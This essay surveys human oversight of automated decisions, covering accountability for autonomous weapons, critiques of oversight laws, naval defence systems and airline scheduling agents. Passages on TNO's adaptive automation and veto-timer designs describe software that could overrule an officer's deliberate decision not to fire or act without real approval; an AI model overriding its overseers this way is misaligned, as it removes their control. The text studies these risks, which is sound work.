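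In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible, since she has agreed to the risk. But her agreement is not very free if she would lose her post by refusing.

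Baum and colleagues offer a more limited solution, based on work by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, a co-author. David Shoemaker holds that nobody owes an answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid, but Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. Someone who sets the conditions for a machine must therefore explain any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything right, though she need not accept blame. The victims' relatives would get an explanation, but perhaps not see anyone face the punishment that Sparrow thinks a war crime requires.

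States could also answer in place of individuals. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons. The paper also notes that a commander who authorised a system long before an attack can deny knowing what it would do. A record of the conditions she set would make that denial harder to sustain.

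### Does accountability make people more careful?

People who expect to answer for a result may prepare better and check more, so naming someone should reduce mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that software developers choose more carefully if they know they will have to justify a deployment.

Experiments only partly support the idea that accountability makes people oversee automation more carefully. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that, in simulated flights, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, which depended instead on whether they already felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a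 rule that names them would add little. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* offers stronger support. Its 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the experimenters had made accountable.

Accountability can also discourage useful interventions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may not correct its mistakes. A manager could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons for a sample of approvals.

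It probably also matters whether the accountable person has anything to decide. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash if they had no meaningful choice. Naming them as accountable would not have given them a choice. If the purpose is to encourage care, it makes more sense to name whoever has time to be careful, which may be the person who bought or configured the system.

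### What people affected by a decision are owed

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were more accurate than a person's. They argue that serious decisions should respond to an individual's circumstances, that software cannot properly consider them, and that the people affected are therefore owed a human judgment. Unlike the argument from testing, this one does not weaken as machines improve.

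Sparrow thinks we owe it even to enemies that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them and that their relatives can learn who decided and why. He later developed the point into an argument about respect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies to him that autonomous weapons do not differ in this way from weapons armies already accept. Sparrow's earlier paper partly anticipates this reply by condemning anti-personnel mines on similar grounds.

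The argument applies oddly to ship defence, because the target is usually a missile or drone, to which nobody owes anything. The people who are owed something are those the ship might hit by mistake, such as the crew of a friendly jet, and they would presumably prefer whichever arrangement identified them most accurately.

The argument is stronger in public services, but it can be hard to tell which decision needs the human. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes a five-month study at an English local authority. Software searched social-care notes for older people likely to be at risk of falling, and call-centre staff then phoned them and arranged help. Members of the project team often reminded one another that a person decided what care to offer, but the software largely determined who received a call. The team considered two ways of adding human control. Both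 applied only to people the software flagged, so no human would have reviewed the cases it missed.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want decisions they can understand and argue with. He doubts that they really want a reviewer, since the outcome may depend on which reviewer they get. If he is right, a good explanation and a fair appeal may matter more than approval beforehand, at least when the decision is reversible.

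### Different arguments, different rules

| Argument | Who is needed | Would advance authorisation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cannot cover everything | A competent checker with independent information; the name is unimportant | Only if the system hands unfamiliar cases back |
| Orders should not conflict | Someone whose order prevails | Yes, if it is clear who sets the conditions |
| Somebody must answer for harm | An identifiable person, who need not touch the controls | Often, if that person could have taken precautions |
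| Accountable people take more care | Someone with a real choice and time to make it | Often, because there is more time beforehand |
| People are owed a human judgment | Someone who considers the individual case | Usually not |

These aims can conflict. A second checker may catch more mistakes but make each checker feel less responsible. A senior official is easy to hold accountable but may know less about the radar than the sailor operating it. If the aim is compensation, an insured company is more useful than either. A law that requires only "a human" leaves these choices open, which is why Crootof and colleagues urge lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just inserting a person.

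### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) challenges an assumption behind most of these rules, that people can do the oversight required of them. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk-assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

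Green finds that all three approaches fail. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions encourage agencies to add a person who merely signs off on them, although the SCHUFA ruling has since made this harder in Europe. A right to human review after a decision helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it.

Human discretion over automated recommendations often makes decisions worse. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

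The policies that call for "meaningful" input do not define it precisely. They suggest reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider other information. But judges can already disagree, and explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a decision.

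Oversight can also shift blame downwards, a pattern known as the moral crumple zone. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to deploy the system.

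He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself. If a decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Developers would usually run these experiments on laypeople first and then on practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after adopting the algorithm.

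In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's case before the agency could use the algorithm. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, so it may not apply equally to pilots and naval officers, who can practise in simulators where the right answer is known. Averages can also obscure what matters most, because a checker who makes many small mistakes may still be valuable if she prevents one disaster. But Green is right to put the burden of proof on those who rely on human oversight. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons resembles the first stage of his proposal, though it doesn't require public approval and exempts the defensive guns of crewed ships.

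### What would make oversight work?

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to cases in which operators did catch automated errors. They argue that an overseer is effective if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** she can change what happens. A broken stop button does not count.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation and her options.
- **Self-control:** she can pay attention, decide and act on her decision. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
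- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both select the strongest candidates and correct the software's unfairness may find that these aims conflict.

In practice, this means giving the overseer authority, information, competence and time. Competence is not one of the four conditions discussed earlier, but it makes them easier to meet. Time pressure can deprive her of information, and an override available for only a fraction of a second can deprive her of power as well. But a quick decision can still count as control when there is almost nothing to work out, as when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job should be satisfying enough to keep people motivated.

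The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. If they are right, a named person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control can neither reduce the risk nor fairly be blamed. She might still owe an explanation in Kiener's sense if she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

Green doubts whether employers can meet these conditions often enough. Agencies usually adopt software because it outperforms people at some task, and then ask people to judge its work, which can be harder than doing the task. The law does not always help, since Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, does not list time among the things an overseer must have.

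A flight dispatcher with two hours before departure can plausibly meet all four conditions, since she has time to check the weather again before deciding. The naval officer cannot meet them once a missile is in range of her close-range gun. She could have met them that morning, when she chose the gun's settings, if she knew how it behaves and which friendly aircraft might come close.

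## How does a warship's defence system divide decisions between software and officers?

An officer who sets a gun's firing conditions in advance controls one part of a long process, and software carries out most of the rest. This division of work is older than today's ships. The American defence think tank CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, a network that directed the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s. Its computers turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators then ordered the engagement. Modern crews have far more automation, and on many ships they can choose how much of it runs without their approval.

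### From radar echo to shot

There are normally six steps before a ship fires at an object. In the first, *correlation*, software links successive sensor readings that seem to come from the same object into a track. Officers do little here beyond correcting obvious mistakes, such as two tracks for one aircraft, but every later step depends on the result.

*Classification* establishes a craft's type. Software can compare the craft's speed, height and radar emissions with those of known types. If that leaves doubt, a person may have to ask somebody. In one of the experiments that de Greef and Arciszewski report, participants sent chat messages to the craft itself, an air controller or the coastguard.

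*Identification* labels the craft as friendly, neutral or hostile. The evidence includes its height, speed and manoeuvres, whether it keeps to an air or sea lane, and whether it moves in formation. Software or a person has to keep checking, because a craft that has behaved like an airliner for ten minutes may suddenly dive. The simulated Dutch system in these experiments also labelled a track "pending" if the operator had not yet looked at it, and "unknown" if there was too little information about it. An investigator would want to know which label applied, because many pending tracks suggest that the crew ran out of time, while many unknown ones suggest a shortage of data.

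*Threat evaluation* ranks tracks by danger. A hostile track is not always a threat. An enemy patrol boat, for example, may be going home. Arrival time can matter more than distance. A missile 24 kilometres away that closes at 300 metres a second will arrive in 80 seconds, whereas a drone 10 kilometres away that closes at 50 metres a second needs 200. Software does this arithmetic for every track at once. An officer may still change the ranking because of something the software has no record of, such as a warning by voice radio.

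*Weapon assignment* matches weapons to threats. Software can check which weapons are loaded, in range and able to point in the right direction, and then compare plans. Suppose two missiles are approaching and there is time to launch three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. Firing two at the first missile and one at the second lets through an expected 0.3² + 0.3, or 0.39, missiles. Firing all three at the first lets through 0.3³ + 1, or about 1.03, so the first plan is much better if both targets matter equally. If the first missile is heading for a crowded troopship and the second for an empty barge, the second plan is better when the troopship counts for more than about 11 times as much as the barge. Software cannot calculate the ships' relative value from radar data, so somebody has to choose it.

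*Engagement* covers the decision to use force and the shot itself. Afterwards, the crew or the software assesses whether the shot worked and, if necessary, starts again. An officer who approves a shot relies on the results of all five earlier steps and may have time to re-examine only one.

### How Aegis moves the decision earlier

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar, command software and weapons. Crews control much of it through doctrine statements, which specify what the software does automatically when a track meets certain conditions. The real statements are secret, but an invented one might label an unidentified track hostile if it flies below 50 metres, approaches faster than 250 metres a second and comes within 30 kilometres. Another might order the software to engage every hostile track within 20 kilometres.

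*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat-system manuals, requires them to explain what a ship can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, and how entering doctrine selects the system's automated reactions. It covers ships in general and does not name Aegis. On Aegis, an operator in manual mode orders the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the software works out how to hit the target, but a person must approve the shot. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets an active doctrine statement unless someone stops it.

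Auto-Special puts the people on watch on the loop for each shot, but it also depends on decisions made hours or weeks before to write and activate the statement. The person who wrote it, the person who activated it and the captain who answers for the ship may be three different people. The Department of Defense directive permits this advance authorisation.

Anyone who writes a statement has to consider harmless tracks as well as dangerous ones, because the software acts on whatever meets the conditions. Statements can also combine dangerously, even when someone checking each one alone might find nothing wrong. The first invented example is reasonable if it only puts a red symbol on a screen to attract attention. When the second is also active, that symbol leads to a launch, perhaps against a friendly jet flying low with a broken identification transmitter.

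### Phalanx

Phalanx is a ship's gun used in the last few seconds of an attack. It has its own search and tracking radars, so it can work even if the rest of the combat system fails. In automatic mode, it finds a target, evaluates it, fires and checks whether the target is still coming, all without approval, though the operator can stop it with a hold-fire button. In manual mode, it tracks the target and recommends firing, but does not fire until the operator approves.

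Phalanx's software tests whether an object is approaching, whether it could turn to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between limits that the crew can change. It does not check whether an aircraft is transmitting a friendly identification signal, so people have to do most of the identification beforehand, by keeping friendly aircraft away from the ship or leaving the gun in manual mode while they are near.

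### A Dutch design with two pictures

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation, wanted the division of work to change with the situation during a watch. In their design, the officer and the machine each assess every track, and the machine keeps calculating even while the officer is working on the same track. The system stores the two sets of results separately so that they can be compared. If the officer has marked a boat as neutral and the machine's result is "suspect", the software can show her the difference.

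The design has four levels of automation:

| Level | What the machine does | What happens if the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Keeps its own assessment ready for her to call up | Her assessment stands |
| CONSENT | Alerts her when the two assessments differ | Her assessment stands |
| VETO | Acts and notifies her | The machine's action goes ahead |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | The machine's action goes ahead |

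None of these levels has the machine prepare an action and wait for a yes.

Each level applies to a particular task on a particular track. An officer could leave the machine to classify 30 distant airliners while she identifies two unknown boats herself. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) explains that users set upper and lower limits on the automation in advance, through "working agreements". These limits are meant to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that nobody intended to give it. A crew might allow SYSTEM for classification but nothing above CONSENT for engagement.

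#### Missed tracks

One kind of trigger makes the machine intervene when the crew has neglected a single track. In ship defence, the time left usually corresponds to distance, so the machine intervenes when the track crosses a critical range. This happens, for example, if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance, or has not identified a track before it reaches the "identification safety range". A weapon's minimum range is another critical boundary, because the weapon is useless against anything closer.

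This is a sensible safeguard for an officer who is busy with something else. But de Greef and Arciszewski also intend it for someone who is "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences", which is more worrying. An officer may be holding fire because she suspects that the track is an airliner, and the trigger as they describe it does not distinguish her from an officer who never noticed the track. Unless the working agreement forbids it, the software could then overrule a careful decision not to fire. One remedy would be to let officers mark a track "do not engage", so that the software had a record of the refusal.

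#### Too much work

The other trigger is the officer's workload. The software takes over a group of tracks when she has too much to do and returns them when her workload falls. It should take the work that contributes least to her understanding of the situation. Workload is hard to measure because an overloaded officer will probably not stop to report it, and heart rate and similar signals lag behind events. Performance is not a reliable measure either, because people can work extremely hard without performing worse.

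An early version used officers' response times to decide when the machine should help. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, used data from an earlier trial with eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal from the system. The researchers added the standard error of 3 seconds and proposed that the machine help whenever his response time exceeded 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, seven of his 21 responses were slower than the model's normal range.

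The standard error was a poor choice for this purpose. It measures how precisely the average is known, rather than how much individual responses vary, and it shrinks as more data come in. With enough training data, many ordinary responses would count as signs of overload. De Greef and Arciszewski instead noticed that the system produced too few signals to give a continuous reading.

Their later design combines response times with two other measures. One is the number of disagreements between the officer's picture and the machine's, since a growing number suggests she is falling behind. The other is an estimate of how demanding the situation is, based on the number of tracks and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile. The 2007 paper also suggests projecting tracks forward to see how many will soon enter an officer's sector, so that help can arrive before she needs it.

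#### What happened with naval crews

TNO first tested the estimate of demand on 18 university students. The test scenarios had 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way, and the students rated their workload every 100 seconds. Average ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next.

A more realistic trial involved four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of training, they used a workstation connected to a simulated ship to work through scenarios lasting about 20 minutes. Some were conventional air and surface battles, while others involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. The system adapted its level of automation in only some runs. De Greef and Arciszewski report clearly better performance with adaptation, but no difference in participants' reported workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation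 Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), which seems to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects.

In the runs without adaptation, participants took longer to identify tracks and left more signals waiting in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks. They did not rate their workload any higher, so a trigger for adaptation based on their own ratings would have missed the problem. De Greef and Arciszewski think participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other contacts unidentified. One participant said that his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

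The trial was small, with eight people in a simulator, and greater efficiency does not necessarily mean better judgement. A crew that handles many more tracks with a machine's help may or may not notice when the machine is wrong about one of them. Whether they notice matters more than the 60% to someone who will have to answer for the result.

### Two decision aids at sea

In May 2021, the British destroyer HMS Dragon and frigate HMS Lancaster tested two similar programs against a live supersonic missile threat off Scotland, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. Startle monitors the air picture and gives sailors alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea does threat evaluation and weapon assignment, identifying the nearest threat and recommending how to deal with it. Both came from a programme led by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl),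 the defence ministry's research organisation.

The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) quotes a leading seaman on Lancaster, who says that he identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The Navy claims that Sycoiea helps a team identify missiles and choose weapons faster than even the most experienced operator. Both accounts are publicity and give no figures for false alarms or bad recommendations. They show that the software could run alongside a working ship's radar and combat system, but not how far an officer should rely on it.

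The operator can accept or veto the actions Sycoiea recommends, depending on its automation mode (Cooke and Tate, 2023, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*).

### Intelligent Ship

Sycoiea later became part of Dstl's Intelligent Ship project, which connected many programs, or agents, each with its own job, to see how they could work with one another and with officers. Its first phase ended in November 2020 and produced the network and early agents. The second phase, which ended in March 2022, developed ten agents and added Sycoiea.

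One software agent turned written naval orders into data that the others could use. Another, Galileo, divided the mission into tasks. TacNav planned routes that obeyed the international collision rules, ACE managed power and propulsion, and IBIS helped to prioritise repairs after damage. Red Mirror predicted what the enemy would do next. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes how Sycoiea, TacNav and Red Mirror worked with the air-warfare officer and the principal warfare officer in an air attack to assess threats and choose a response.

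#### When the agents disagree

These agents can give conflicting advice. Sycoiea may require the ship to turn so that a weapon can reach its target, while TacNav recommends a different course to avoid a collision. A program called CIAO arbitrated between them and recommended an action. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards for good results.

Settling conflicts this way saves officers time, but it may also hide the conflicts from them. An officer would probably want to know that the recommended turn takes the ship close to a tanker, even if the arbitrator had already rated the risk acceptable. The project tested arbitration only lightly, because every job except navigation had only one agent.

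In the third phase, the project considered several arbitrators at different levels, with one at the top to manage the rest. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) lists four possible techniques, which are fixed rules, which behave the same way every time; optimisation, which searches for the plan with the highest score; reinforcement learning, which CIAO used; and Bayesian methods, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. The project judged the techniques partly by speed and partly by how well people could understand the result. A slightly worse plan with a clear explanation may well be preferable when an officer has to defend the decision afterwards.

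#### Less hurried but less aware

Dstl tested the second-phase system at four events in a simulated operations room. Serving naval officers took the roles of commanding officer, warfare officers, officer of the watch and engineer. In the scenario, an enemy was blockading a vital waterway, represented by a model of the English Channel. At the last event, the researchers compared two arrangements. In one, each officer used separate agents and passed information between them. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly.

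With the agents connected, officers felt less hurried, especially during air defence and damage control, and perhaps less mentally burdened. They also talked to one another less. But in the planning and transit parts of the scenario, their awareness of the situation and their trust in the system seemed to fall. If these results hold up, connecting the agents gives officers more time to make decisions but leaves them less aware of the situation.

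The results may not be reliable, and Cooke and Tate call them only "indicative". There were only five runs and a handful of officers, who had little training on the new software. The connected runs also came first, so the officers may have understood the situation better in the later runs simply because they had seen it before.

A more mundane but probably more reliable finding is that officers at the first two events kept using voice communication to check that the software was doing what they had asked, because many background processes gave little confirmation. They sometimes could not tell whether an agent had failed to find a plan or was still calculating. The developers built a dashboard to show this, but the servers could not run it alongside everything else at the final event.

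The project also applied Red Mirror's method to its own ship. The program used only what an enemy could see from outside, and it predicted the ship's changes of course with 50% to 90% accuracy, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. Predictable software makes it easier for an officer to set sensible limits beforehand, but it also helps the enemy.

#### The last phase

In Phase 3, the researchers considered only air defence and designed the team from scratch, basing it on the work instead of existing naval ranks. They looked for "hot spots", moments when a decision was complex or urgent enough to put the system and its operators under pressure. They then used the time available, the risk and the complexity to judge whether software should act alone, work alongside a person or only support one.

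Tate and Cooke also propose a separate program to manage the team, which would assign tasks, apply ethical and policy limits, and help people keep track of what the agents are doing. They want clear rules about when the level of automation may change, so that officers always know which decisions are theirs. In peacetime, an officer might take manual control just to stay in practice. The phase 3 team is still a proposal, and the project never tested its agents on data with the noise and gaps that real sensors produce, which is a serious omission for software meant to work in battle.

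### Dutch agents that negotiate a plan

Canadian researchers had treated a frigate as a multi-agent system more than a decade earlier. *Combat resource allocation planning in naval engagements* (Benaskeur, Bossé and Blodgett, 2007) studied how Halifax-class frigates could allocate their defences, with both people and software making decisions. TNO's later work illustrates what the software agents do.

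*Autonomous Planning for Surface Engagement using a Multi-Agent System* (De Gier, Nijsten and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstrator with three main agents. The sensor agent searches for and tracks contacts, the mobility agent steers, and the engagement agent chooses weapons and the order of targets. The simulated ship escorts a valuable vessel, such as an oil tanker, through a narrow strait while three small hostile boats approach.

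Each agent first makes a plan for its own equipment and then sends requests to the others. For example, the engagement agent may request that the ship turn at a certain time so that the gun can bear on a boat. If the mobility agent cannot do that, it rejects the request and proposes a later time. The requests continue until the separate plans fit together. A coordinator passes messages between the agents and can detect when the exchange is looping, but does not interpret the messages' contents.

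A utility function guides the agents. It scores each aspect of a predicted situation, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose staying with the tanker scores 0.9 for the tanker's safety and 0.5 for the ship's own, while leaving scores 0.2 and 0.95. With weights of 0.7 for the tanker and 0.3 for the ship, staying scores higher overall (0.78 against about 0.43). With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, leaving scores higher (about 0.88 against 0.54).

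The demonstrator produced this kind of reversal. The ship engaged all three boats when its mission was to protect the tanker, but when its mission was to preserve itself, it fought two and broke away, leaving the third chasing the tanker. The crew remains "the ultimate decision maker" and can reject the plan. But whoever sets the weights has already made the most important moral choice, and an officer under attack might not realise that a weight had led to the recommendation. Operators can change the weights during a mission, but specialists have to prepare the underlying functions beforehand.

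#### Explaining the plan to officers

In a later version called IMMENS, a "director" agent guides the negotiation and decides which plans to show the command team. *IMMENS* (Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, 2022) also describes ways for officers to understand and change those plans. If an officer selects a medical evacuation, the screen highlights the helicopter it needs, the helicopter's position and the goal the evacuation serves. Officers can also choose "plays", templates for familiar responses. The software fills in a play's details, and the officer can simulate its effects before starting it.

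Three Dutch navy experts reviewed a demonstration in which two fighter jets approached a frigate that was still evacuating wounded sailors. They liked the plays and the simulation, but struggled with the scores. One asked how to weigh a large loss in submarine defence against a small gain in the safety of personnel. They also did not agree that highlighting connections showed the software's reasoning. This criticism is fair because a line between a helicopter and a goal does not explain why the plan uses that helicopter now.

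The evaluation also found that when an officer gives a colleague an order by voice, the software has no record of it and may continue with a plan that the crew has already abandoned. The crew would have to enter such orders, or the system would need a way to detect them, because better algorithms alone would not fix the problem.

### Different levels for different steps

In TNO's more recent work, the division varies from one step to the next. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, studied how people supervise uncrewed boats, so their results apply only indirectly to a frigate's own defences. Two naval experts compared an interface in which the software proposed tasks for approval with one in which it pursued goals and people could intervene only afterwards. Neither was better in every situation. Two more experts then reviewed a design combining the two, in which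 software gathers and interprets data, ranks the possible actions for a person to choose from, and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself.

The mixed design requires human approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions. A more detailed version, however, lets the system act after approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". The paper classes this as having a human in the loop, but it does not meet Baum and Laux's test, because the action goes ahead even if the person has fallen asleep. The same design lets crews lock critical tasks to human approval so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during the mission. But if the veto timer still runs, the lock does not guarantee that a person has approved the action.

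### Why designers keep people involved

Barnhoorn and colleagues give the fullest reasons for meaningful human control, which they consider necessary to make autonomous weapons ethically, legally, operationally and diplomatically acceptable. They add that people have general intelligence, can be held accountable, and may have information that the machine lacks. Tate and Cooke mention British policy and the limits of automation. They expect that smaller crews will eventually be possible, although the project did not aim for them.

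Other texts give more practical reasons. De Gier and colleagues want to help smaller crews manage more complicated ships, and they keep people in charge without arguing for it at length. Arciszewski and colleagues want a system that its users will accept. In TNO's adaptive design, safety is mainly a reason for the machine to back up the person, while legislators usually want the reverse. A ship can use both arrangements if someone has already decided whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree.

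Tate and Cooke point out that ships generally still have manual controls for use after a failure or damage, but future systems may be too complex, or crews too small, for anyone to take over. An officer could then have the legal authority to decide without the practical means to do so.

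## How does an airline operations centre divide decisions between software agents and people?

Airline staff usually have time to approve a decision before it takes effect, unlike a ship's crew under attack. In MASDIMA, a multi-agent system that researchers in Porto developed with data from the airline TAP Portugal, software agents negotiate a repair to a disrupted schedule, and a human supervisor approves or rejects it. But MASDIMA would also replace most of the specialists who now advise the supervisor, making it harder for the supervisor to judge a plan well.

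### From a late aircraft to a plan

*Towards an Autonomous and Intelligent Airline Operations Control* (Castro, Rocha and Oliveira, 2012) proposes reorganising the kind of office in which an aircraft manager, a crew manager and passenger services each handle their own part of a disruption. They work alongside dispatchers and maintenance staff, and a supervisor makes the final decisions.

Operations centre staff usually solve the aircraft problem first, then find a crew, and deal with the passengers last, relying heavily on experience and rules of thumb. The fixed order keeps the work manageable, but early choices limit later ones. For example, staff may settle on a swap that gets an aircraft away ten minutes sooner before they notice that it makes 40 people miss their connections.

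MASDIMA gives the aircraft, crew and passenger problems to three separate agents, which must negotiate with each other. First, a monitor agent watches for events such as a technical fault or an absent crew member, and works out which flights an event affects and whether this amounts to a problem. If so, it requests a solution from a supervisor agent. No person approves this filtering, so the human supervisor may never hear of an event that the monitor agent wrongly dismissed.

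The supervisor agent then calls for proposals. The aircraft agent tries to minimise aircraft delay and cost, the crew agent does the same for crews, and the passenger agent tries to minimise trip time and passenger costs. None of them can produce a complete plan alone. The aircraft agent starts with its own best option and requests matching crew and passenger arrangements from the other two. If they cannot supply them, it tries its next best option. The other agents also start with their own best options, so the supervisor agent may receive three different plans.

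The aircraft and crew agents search by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre plan. The passenger agent uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. After each round, the supervisor agent sends the three agents feedback on their proposals, which they use to learn what to propose next.

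The human supervisor sees the winning plan, which might swap two aircraft, call in a reserve crew member and send some passengers to Frankfurt on another flight. If she approves it, she rates it from 0 to 10 and another agent enters it in the schedule. If she rejects it, she rates each part of the plan on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The supervisor agent then adjusts its weights based on those ratings and starts a new negotiation.

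This is a real approval step, because the schedule does not change if the supervisor does nothing. But an earlier version may have given her more information. *Quantifying Quality Operational Costs in a Multi-Agent System for Airline Operations Recovery* (Castro and Oliveira, 2009) describes software that presents several ranked solutions, with details to help her choose. A supervisor who sees only the top solution has to guess what the alternatives were.

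### How the software scores a plan

The supervisor agent scores each proposal on six measures. It divides each measure by its largest value, so that minutes and euros become fractions it can add together, and combines them as follows:

score = a₁(w₁·AD + w₂·AC) + a₂(w₃·CD + w₄·CC) + a₃(w₅·PT + w₆·PC)

AD and AC are the fractions for aircraft delay and cost, CD and CC for crew delay and cost, and PT and PC for passenger trip time and cost. The three *a* weights set the importance of aircraft, crew and passengers, and the six *w* weights set the importance of each measure. Each set of weights adds up to 1. In the TAP test, the *a* weights were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Aircraft delay had a *w* weight of 0.25, and the other five measures had 0.15 each.

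Suppose an aircraft develops a fault. Proposal A is to swap in another aircraft with a reserve crew, and proposal B is to wait for the repair. The figures are invented.

| Measure | A: swap | B: wait | A as a fraction | B as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft delay | 15 min | 60 min | 0.25 | 1 |
| Aircraft cost | €4,000 | €2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crew delay | 15 min | 60 min | 0.25 | 1 |
| Crew cost | €3,000 | €1,500 | 1 | 0.5 |
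| Extra passenger trip time | 15 min | 60 min | 0.25 | 1 |
| Passenger cost | €500 | €2,000 | 0.25 | 1 |

With the test's weights, A scores 0.34(0.0625 + 0.15) + 0.33(0.0375 + 0.15) + 0.33(0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.159, and B scores about 0.284. An airline wants less of all six things, so A's lower score makes it the better option.

Castro and colleagues report the quality of the winning plans as a "utility", for which higher is better. The two methods they compared averaged 0.787 and 0.852. These cannot be raw scores, because both sets of weights add up to 1 and even a plan with the worst value on every measure would score only 0.334. The reported numbers are consistent with one minus the score, although the researchers do not mention that step. On this scale, A has a utility of 0.841 and B has a utility of 0.716.

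Suppose the supervisor rejects A because a storm is coming and she wants to keep the reserve crew for the evening. MASDIMA gives her no way to enter that reason. The closest she can come is to mark the crew cost as too high. If the agent then moves the *w* weights to 0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, A scores 0.259 and B scores 0.217, so B wins. She gets the plan she wanted, but the new weights reflect an objection to crew cost rather than her concern about the storm. If they carry over to later disruptions, the supervisor on the next shift will be approving plans influenced by a colleague's workaround.

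Dividing by the largest value can also let a losing proposal change which of the others wins, assuming that value comes from the proposals under comparison. For example, a proposal C could be identical to B except that the airline hires an outside aircraft for €40,000. Nobody would choose C over B, but including it makes the largest aircraft cost ten times higher, which shrinks the difference between A and B on that measure to almost nothing. With the new weights, A scores 0.167 and B 0.171, so A wins again. A supervisor who saw only the winner could not know that C had changed the result.

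### The test on TAP's disruptions

Castro and colleagues tested the system on 20 randomly selected disruptions from September 2009, which affected 20 flights and 1,823 passengers, with an expected delay of about 25 minutes per flight. They compared what TAP's staff had done with two automated methods, one that solved the aircraft, crew and passenger problems in the usual order and one that negotiated. Because some of the searching is random, they ran each automated method 100 times and averaged the results, leaving out the highest and lowest values.

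| Average result | TAP staff | Automated, in sequence | Automated, negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft delay (minutes) | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Passenger trip time (minutes) | 41 | 28 | 15 |
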